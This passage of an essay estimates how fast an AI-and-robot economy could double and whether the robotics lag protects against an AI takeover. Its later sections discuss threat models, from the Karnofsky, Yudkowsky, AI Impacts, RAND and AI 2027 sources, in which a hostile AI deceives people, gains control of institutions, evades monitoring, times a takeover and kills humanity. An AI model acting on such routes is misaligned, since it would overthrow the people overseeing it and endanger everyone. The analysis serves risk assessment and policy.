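Forethought makes several other adjustments. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. Forethought thinks running factories day and night would more than make up for the labour cost. It also guesses that superhuman management could make the same equipment two to four times as productive. It concludes that the first doubling would take about a year or less. Most of the drop from two years to one depends on the guess about management.

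Forethought also estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock would do three times as much work, and Forethought doubles this because an AI would direct the robot as well as the best workers direct themselves. The robot would then earn $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. The same calculation with a $30,000 robot gives Binder's six-week payback.

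A doubling time of five months is too short, because the $100,000 price is for a robot from a factory that already exists. A company can spread the cost of a factory over ten years, but doubling the number of robots in one year requires new factories to pay for themselves within that year, which raises the factory cost per robot tenfold. Building the factories in weeks would also be very expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then lowers it to about one year by assuming that AI removes the cost of human planning and design, which might be half the price of a robot.

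Forethought has less confidence in this estimate than in the one for factories. Its main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". Over six years, a one-year doubling time would produce 64-fold growth, compared with fourfold growth for a three-year doubling time. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

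### Input-output analysis

A factory can't copy itself without steel, electricity and builders, but Forethought's ratio for manufacturing leaves out the mines, power stations and construction firms that supply them. Binder includes these industries by using the same tables of trade between industries as in his breakdown of tasks. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method, called input-output analysis, in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his forecast was within a couple of percentage points.

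In a toy economy with two industries, a machine in a steel mill makes 10 tons of steel a year. A machine in a workshop makes 2 new machines a year, each of which takes 5 tons of steel. With 100 machines, the fastest growth comes from putting 50 in mills and 50 in workshops. The mills make 500 tons, exactly what the workshops need to build 100 new machines, so the economy doubles in a year. With 20 machines in mills and 80 in workshops, there would be only 200 tons of steel, enough for 40 new machines, and growth would fall to 40%. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth rate for such an economy and the mix of industries that achieves it.

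For many industries, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. Per unit of output, A gives the materials each industry uses up, D the equipment it has to replace, and B the stock of buildings and machines it needs. Everything the economy makes is used up as materials, replaces worn-out equipment or adds to the stock, and von Neumann's rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. In the toy economy, making m machines a year takes 0.5m machines in workshops and another 0.5m in mills to make the 5m tons of steel required. If nothing wears out, m = g × m, so g is 1, or 100% a year. If new machines could start work as soon as they were finished, compounding would shorten the doubling time from a year to about eight months.

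Binder uses the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of them. In his calculation, a $30,000 robot that works nonstop does the work of about four full-time employees, and a $425,000 share of a data centre does the work of more than a hundred. The table shows how the doubling time changes as he adds each cost.

| Costs included | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night, with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
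|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Plus robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Plus mining and fossil fuels that need twice the capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Plus delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for buildings | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Plus consumption at one standard estimate of how much people would save | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

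Binder expects a robot economy to be somewhere between the last two columns, which gives a doubling time of about 9 to 14 months before consumption. He also calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. Tables for 18 other industrial countries give similar results, so the estimate isn't specific to American industry.

In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robots would make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Although a robot would pay for itself in weeks, the economy would take a year to double because it mostly has to copy buildings, machine tools and power stations.

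The cost of robots still matters more than Binder's essay suggests. In his technical version, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's working hours, though he writes in the essay that such a rise would not significantly affect the growth rate. Agility's planned price for Digit, $200,000, is nearly seven times the price Binder assumes. A robot that cost $60,000, worked half as fast as a person and ran for 12 hours a day would be eight times as expensive per unit of work as the robot he assumes. Two years is therefore a reasonable estimate of the doubling time if the first capable robots resemble today's machines.

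### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The one-year doubling time applies to an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the toy economy, suppose that 80 of the 100 machines are ovens that can only make bread, 10 are mills, and 10 are workshops.

| Year | Ovens | Machines in mills and workshops | Total | Growth over the previous year |
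|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 33% |
| 3 | 80 | 160 | 240 | 50% |
| 4 | 80 | 320 | 400 | 67% |

The self-copying part of the economy doubles every year from the start, but the economy as a whole takes about two and a half years to double and another year and a half to double again.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same for 71 American industries, while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to double, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder treats electricity output as the best single measure of the economy's size. At today's working hours, it doubles after 4.3 years, again 1.9 years later, and a third time 1.5 years after that. Running factories day and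 night cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but construction delays raise it to about four.

Saving more speeds up growth until people reinvest about 70% of what they produce. Beyond that, the machinery industries can't expand any faster. If people reinvest half and new buildings and equipment take half a year to come into use, electricity doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most, since people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing. In *AI 2027*, where the robot economy also doubles in about a year, old equipment provides a larger boost.

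Small investments would delay the change surprisingly little. In a simpler model, an economy that puts 13% of its output into the self-copying sector doubles in about five years, while one that puts in 0.1% doubles in about twelve. Cutting investment 130-fold adds only seven years because the sector keeps doubling and soon outgrows the initial investment.

All these times start when AI and robots can already do every job at roughly the costs Binder assumes, so they come after the capability lag and cost parity, though some of the building could overlap with both. In his model, about 20 million robots are at work around the fourth year if factories run day and night. Binder acknowledges that the transition would take longer if investors were slow to start, and less time if industry had already shifted towards automation before AGI arrived. He models a planner who always makes the best investment.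 Real companies would sometimes build the wrong factories, so his figures are closer to the fastest possible path than to a forecast.

### What a lead is worth

If output doubles every T years, a country that starts t years ahead of an otherwise equal rival has 2^(t/T) times the rival's output. In Binder's example, a two-year lead with a one-year doubling time gives four times the output.

| Head start | Output doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
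|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 32 times | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |

If output doubled every year, a country whose robots arrived a year later than its rival's would have half its rival's output for as long as both kept doubling. In today's economy, where output grows a few percent a year, the same delay would leave the country only a few percent behind.

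Early in the transition, a lead gives a smaller advantage than the table suggests. In Binder's model with today's working hours, a country two years ahead would have quadrupled its electricity output after a little over six years. Its rival would have doubled its output by then, so the leader would be ahead by a factor of two instead of four. The rival could also buy the leader's robots or copy its factories.

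A country can also overtake by consuming less. In one of Binder's examples, two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything, but one of them reinvests only half. The country that reinvests everything produces about twice as much as the other after two years and about five times as much after four. This gap keeps widening, unlike the fixed advantage from a head start. That is one reason the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill consider, in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. Binder couldn't find reliable tables for China, but he expects it to grow somewhat faster than the United States because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

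Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to 30 years of technological advantage. An economy growing at 2.3% a year takes 30 years to double, but a country that doubled its GDP only by building more factories would have twice as many of the same weapons, not newer ones. Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, so it supports only an advantage in quantity, which could be enough to decide a war fought mainly with shells and drones.

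### Whether growth would keep accelerating

Binder expects better production methods to shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, even with no new inventions. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he removes things that firms buy only because they employ people, such as offices and payroll services. He also assumes that firms would build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine designed to last 30 years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year. Finally, he lets firms return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery, since labour would be cheap. By his calculation, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017. He is most confident about removing the offices and services, which alone gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months with fast construction.

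Forethought expects the doubling time to keep falling as manufacturers gain experience. It argues that if robots and other machinery cost half as much to make, they can multiply twice as fast. In most industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times. Forethought's estimate for robots is one to five doublings, and the figure for the economy as a whole is three. If costs halve every three doublings and the first doubling takes one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. After a little over five years, output would be 512 times its starting level and would be doubling every six or seven weeks. Forethought thinks the shortest possible doubling time might be days or weeks, judging by how fast fruit flies and rats multiply.

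Construction time weakens this argument, because cheaper machines don't get built any sooner. Binder gives a formula for a one-industry economy in which new capital takes τ years to come into use:

g = q × e^(−gτ)

With q at 2 and a delay of half a year, the growth rate g is 1.13 per year and output doubles in about seven months. Halving the cost of machinery doubles q to 4 but raises g by only half, to 1.7, and each further cut in cost helps less. Forethought notes that one kind of equipment whose cost falls slowly could hold back everything else. Growth will probably accelerate somewhat after the first few doublings, but a doubling time of weeks would require much faster building as well as cheaper machines.

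### Objections and replies

One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all this output, since firms produce things because people want them. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could support at least three doublings. Further growth would depend on new wants, on owners who value expansion for its own sake, or on military competition, as another reader suggested. Weak demand could therefore limit how long fast growth lasts, but it would have little effect on how soon it starts.

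Governments might forbid the build-out, but Binder, like Shulman, expects the factories would then move to places with looser rules. If the United States and China both banned it, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. Forethought's summary of its interview with him likewise describes restraint as unstable under competition. This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a weaker one against an agreement among the few countries that control advanced chips, because a robot economy needs those chips from the start and new suppliers would take years to build up. Binder's fastest figures assume that AI eliminates regulatory delays.

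Firms also take time to adopt new technology. Binder thinks this would postpone the explosion without preventing it, and that a few years are "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That holds for the date of AGI but not for the robotics lag, which many estimates put at only a few years. By Binder's own arithmetic, a two-year delay also leaves a country with three quarters less output than a rival that didn't wait. He adds, much as Patel argued to Amodei, that AI workers would be like newly arrived skilled labourers, but the comparison fits software better than robots.

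Raw materials are a smaller obstacle than they seem. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings, and that poorer ores of all kinds would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. Oil is the exception, because building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of what is left. With factories running day and night, Binder calculates a doubling time of 1.5 years on solar power with batteries and 1.4 years on nuclear power, compared with 0.9 on fossil fuels. He later agreed with a reader that the four hours of battery storage he assumed could not make solar power reliable, so the solar doubling time is probably too low.

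Chips are harder to assess. When a reader expected them to become the bottleneck, Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that they are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers can make up for long lead times by building more plants at once. But he admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail, and that his tables might hide the problem by grouping chips with a larger industry. The tables also show how much chip equipment costs, but not how few firms can make it.

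The broadest objection comes from Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post that shares the interview with Binder. Grilo writes that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder would accept part of this, since he writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. His tables show what an economy could do if machines did every job and owners reinvested heavily. Whether machines will do every job depends on robot hands, repairs and tacit knowledge, and the tables contain no evidence about these. How much owners would reinvest depends on politics and competition, for which Binder has arguments but no data.

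## Whether the lag matters for the risk of an AI takeover

Forethought expects that, other things being equal, a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to power depend on new physical infrastructure that AI controls. Other writers think a hostile AI could take power before capable robots exist, because people would do the physical work for it. If they are right, a long robotics lag would give little protection against a takeover.

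In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power over humanity's future against people's wishes. Both sides of this dispute assume for the sake of argument that an AI would attempt one.

An AI takeover could have three quite different outcomes. In a loss of control, people can no longer reliably correct AI systems or switch them off, though they might later recover that ability. In permanent disempowerment, people survive but can never regain the power to decide their own future. The third outcome is human extinction. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) warns of an "irreversible loss of human control", which would amount to permanent disempowerment if the systems in question ran most of the world.

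### The argument that a hostile AI doesn't need robots

The argument assumes that a hostile AI needs physical action, because someone has to keep its computers running and stop people from switching them off. An AI can get people to do this by paying, persuading or deceiving them, or by managing them at work. It can also gain influence over governments, companies and armies, which already command people, before it controls many machines. An AI could therefore take power before capable robots exist.

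Hardly anyone disputes that a hostile AI would need physical action to take over. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who expect great economic benefits from robots, write that digital AI "acts on the physical world only through human hands". The disagreement is about how much humans would do for such an AI.

Holden Karnofsky gives one of the fullest versions of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines that around 2036 a company develops an AI that can do anything a remote worker could do. Using a report by Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces and reserves, or 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so there might soon be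 billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet. His argument doesn't require any copy to be cleverer than a human expert.

People could try to switch off the AIs' computers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AIs to find a way to protect enough computers from shutdown, partly through human allies.

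Two replies on the Effective Altruism Forum question Karnofsky's scenario. *Some thoughts on “AI could defeat all of us combined”* points out that all the AIs have to coordinate smoothly, which Karnofsky openly assumes. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* tentatively concludes that he leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of real events. Both objections are stronger if there are no robots, because the AIs would also have to coordinate large numbers of human helpers, many of them in rival countries. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or states wouldn't help if all their AIs worked together against people, but this also assumes that the AIs can coordinate smoothly.

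Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* on its companion website. They think a superintelligence might need only a couple of human assistants and no robots. They note that some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. When OpenAI turned off its GPT-4o model, many users demanded it back, although the model had not tried to recruit anyone. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

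These examples show that AI can attract loyalty and get people to act on false information. They are weak evidence that people would do dangerous work for an AI, or keep working for it for many years. Asking a company to restore a product takes almost no effort, and the parade-goers only gave up an evening.

Ordinary employment is better evidence that people would work for an AI. Millions of people work for companies whose owners they have never met and whose plans they don't know. In the interview published by Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo says he expects superintelligent AI to begin by paying millions of people to build its factories. They could take these jobs without siding with AI against humanity.

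But wages only attract workers while money, contracts and courts still function, and an AI that openly seized power could wreck the economy that supplied its labour. It could get human help much more easily if its takeover looked lawful than if it looked like an attack, so control of institutions matters a great deal to this argument.

An AI could gain that control without robots if officials and managers handed over their decisions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that almost everyone with access to the AI Agent-5 talks to it for hours every day, and that those who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. Real institutions would probably adopt AI more slowly, for the reasons Dario Amodei gave about lawyers and security staff. However, the same competition would push them to hand over decisions, whether or not robotics advances.

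### Dependence on people as a safeguard

AI Impacts, a research group, published the clearest argument that an AI's dependence on people protects them. The argument responds to a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth suddenly falling over dead. AI Impacts replies that the AI would lose too, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires a global supply chain where much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads.

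An AI might be able to learn all this work, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of its skills without practising them, even if it had robots with hands as good as a person's. Killing everyone before practising would risk its own survival. It could instead force or persuade the relevant experts to keep working, but it would need nearly all of them, in many countries.

The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so wants to survive. An AI without such goals might not care about running out of power, but it would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people murder others and then kill themselves, so an AI's dependence on humans can't rule out its doing something similar.

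A commenter on Timothy Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, argues that knowledge alone is not enough, since Europeans who had reached the New World without modern tools or weapons would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. The comparison fits AI less well, because AI would start in a world full of factories whose owners are willing to sell to it.

A reader of the AI Impacts essay objected that it never tries to solve the problems from the AI's point of view, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. For example, an AI could take over without a working chip plant if it could build one before too many of its chips failed. If chips failed at random after an average of six years, 1% would still work after about 28 years. If they all wore out at about the same age, nearly all would be gone within seven. Either way, the AI would have years to restart production. Electricity is a much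 tighter limit, because power stations constantly need fuel and repairs. A small set of solar panels could power a few computers, but not the industry needed to replace them.

AI's dependence on human workers also ends when the lag does. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are useful for many things but the best solution to almost none. For example, doctors using AI often make worse diagnoses than the AI alone, but diagnosis involves only thinking. Until robots improve, people will still be the best available workers for many physical jobs, so this argument mostly applies after the lag ends.

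As long as an AI depends on human labor, it has a reason to keep people alive. It would also have a reason to keep them obedient, as rulers have depended on farmers and soldiers while still giving them orders. People could use the AI's dependence against it by refusing to work, but they would have to agree that it was hostile and act together. They might also have to endure disruptions to hospitals and food supplies that rely on the same AI systems.

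### How each premise fares for each outcome

| Premise or conclusion | Loss of control | Permanent disempowerment | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile AI needs physical action | Little beyond the normal running of its computers | Yes, for as long as it holds power | Yes, even after society has collapsed |
| People can supply it | Yes, mostly by doing their ordinary jobs | Only if enough of them keep working until robots replace them | Only in the early stages |
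| Control of institutions can come before control of machines | Yes, and this may itself be the loss of control | Yes, but the AI must keep that control throughout the lag | Yes, but institutions without people can't do any work |
| The AI needs no capable robots | Probably true | True if people can't reverse the takeover during the lag | Probably false if the AI wants to survive |

Loss of control depends least on robots. If officials follow an AI's advice on nearly everything, and nobody can tell when that advice serves the AI's own aims, people have lost control even if they still do all the physical work.

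Of the possible outcomes, human extinction depends most on machines. In Cotra and Lee, Cotra says it appears to require self-sufficient AI. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, he writes that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

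Vermeer's team found that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating without people. The last is necessary because the AI would still have to act after society had begun to collapse, so human helpers could start the process but probably not finish it.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, replies that the AI would not need to hurry. Once people lost control they would probably never regain it, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. It could take power with human help and stop needing people decades later. If this is right, the AI's dependence on people only postpones extinction unless they regain control during the lag.

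The hardest part of the dispute to judge is whether people could resist an AI that depended on their labor. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers for twenty years would have to train a new generation of them and keep them all compliant. But governments have ruled larger populations against their wishes for longer, using soldiers and police drawn from the same population. A long lag gives people more chances to resist but does not make resistance likely.

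### Acting early or waiting for robots

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that a rational AI would attempt a takeover only if it had a realistic chance of success. Such an AI could compare its chances while it still relied on people with its chances once it had robots. Waiting carries a risk, because people might discover its aims and correct it, or replace it with a different system.

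Suppose that the AI would succeed 30% of the time if it acted at once and 90% of the time if it waited for robots. If people have a 20% chance each year of discovering or replacing it, its chance of success after waiting L years is 0.9 × 0.8^L. The table shows the chance of a takeover when the AI picks whichever option is more likely to succeed, and includes a less watchful society for comparison. All the probabilities are invented.

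| Lag | Chance of takeover if people have a 20% chance a year of stopping the AI | Chance of takeover if they have a 5% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 72% (the AI waits) | 86% (the AI waits) |
| 5 years | 30% (the AI acts at once) | 70% (the AI waits) |
| 20 years | 30% (the AI acts at once) | 32% (the AI waits) |

In the more watchful society, the AI stops waiting for robots if the lag is longer than about five years, so a lag of twenty years makes people no safer than a lag of five. The risk never falls below 30%, the AI's chance of success without robots. Writers who think robots are unnecessary in effect put this chance close to 90%, while those who argue that the AI would depend on people put it close to zero. The chance should be much lower for extinction than for loss of control.

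The lag also protects people much better if they are looking for a hostile AI. In the model, with a five-year lag, raising the yearly chance of stopping the AI from 5% to 20% cuts the risk from 70% to 30%. The model leaves out a good deal, including that an AI might misjudge its chances and that even a failed attempt could kill many people. It also holds fixed the AI's chance of succeeding without robots, which would improve if the AI spent the lag gaining influence over governments.

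### The delay in *AI 2027*

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 "could plausibly launch an overt coup right now" in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down. It builds up its power within the existing political system instead. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that it cares more about reliability than speed. People still have the advantage in physical capabilities and control nuclear weapons, and the AI would lose almost nothing by starting to colonise space a few years later. The AI that replaces it kills almost everyone in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the coup first became possible.

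The robotics lag accounts for at most about two years of this delay, and the AI's caution for the rest. During 2028 the AI needs human builders for its factories. By late 2029 everyone knows that the AI would completely overpower people if it turned on them. It still waits at least another half a year, because it wants to be sure of winning and people keep giving it permission to expand, and then kills them when they get in the way of its factories.

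Those two years matter because billions of people are alive during them, but they don't give people a second chance to keep control. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of doing so, and the construction boom that depends on human workers comes after that. In their scenario, people could still cripple the AI during 2028 by refusing to work, but they see no reason to, because the economy is booming, earlier warnings about AI have not come true, and the monitoring that should have exposed the AI has failed. Since the AI still needs human workers, it seeks people's trust instead of using force, and its good behaviour makes them trust it more.

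The slowdown ending suggests that the length of the lag isn't decisive in the story. People survive only in that ending, although robots follow superhuman AI sooner there than in the race ending. They survive because the oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down after a whistleblower leaks the researchers' suspicions of Agent-4. Both endings are fiction, so the comparison shows what Kokotajlo and colleagues think matters but doesn't test whether they are right.

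### What people could do with one, five or twenty years

In the Rodriguez interview, Kokotajlo proposes two ways to reduce the risk. He wants more research on hardware that would let the United States and China each check that the other is keeping to an agreement on AI, because he doesn't expect them to trust each other. He thinks it would be relatively easy to track where most AI chips are and whether they are switched on. It would take more research to tell whether a chip is training a new model or only running an existing one, and still more to do this without exposing state secrets. He also wants AI companies to be more open. He thinks it would be unacceptable for a company to fully automate its AI research and for the public to find out six months later.

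A one-year lag would give governments time for little more than the measures they had already prepared. They could count the chips, decide who may control new robot factories and require companies to disclose what their AI systems do. They probably couldn't develop the harder verification technology from scratch. Denain and Rivière estimate that robot factories take only six to nine months to build in China, so the first new ones could open before many legislatures had passed a law.

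A five-year lag might give governments enough time to finish the verification research and negotiate a treaty, if they started at once. They could also train enough people to run the power grid and other essential services without AI, so that switching off a hostile system would do much less harm. A twenty-year lag would allow far more research into whether AI systems have the aims their developers intended. But people would also come to rely on AI more, and fewer would remember how to manage without it, so the early years of a long lag may be the most useful.

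People might not notice that they needed to act. AI Impacts thinks people would find it easier to spot an AI practising chip manufacture or running its own electricity grid than to detect hidden aims. This is probably true, but companies would have good reason to order the same practice, since automating chip plants is profitable. A chip plant full of robots would look much the same whether or not the AI running it was hostile.

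Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he doubts that people could rely on them to stop a takeover in time. He compares hostile AIs to people in civil wars and revolutions, who can quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. He thinks such AIs might behave well for years, and that a few isolated incidents wouldn't make the world stop using AI.

Cotra wants researchers to track how many people an AI still depends on, which governments could count without knowing the AI's aims. Governments could also keep that number high by requiring human staff in essential jobs at power stations and chip plants. Competition would make such a rule hard to maintain, because a country that delayed full automation would fall behind its rivals in industrial output.

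Slowing down AI software would not preserve this safeguard by itself. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out on their If Anyone Builds It site, the longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots there will be for it to take over. In *AI 2040*, a treaty holds superintelligence back for ten years, but by then robots do nearly all paid work, so a hostile superintelligence would hardly need people even at first. The scenario's plan relies on researchers using those years to make AI trustworthy. A treaty that also kept people in essential physical jobs would give them some protection if the research failed.
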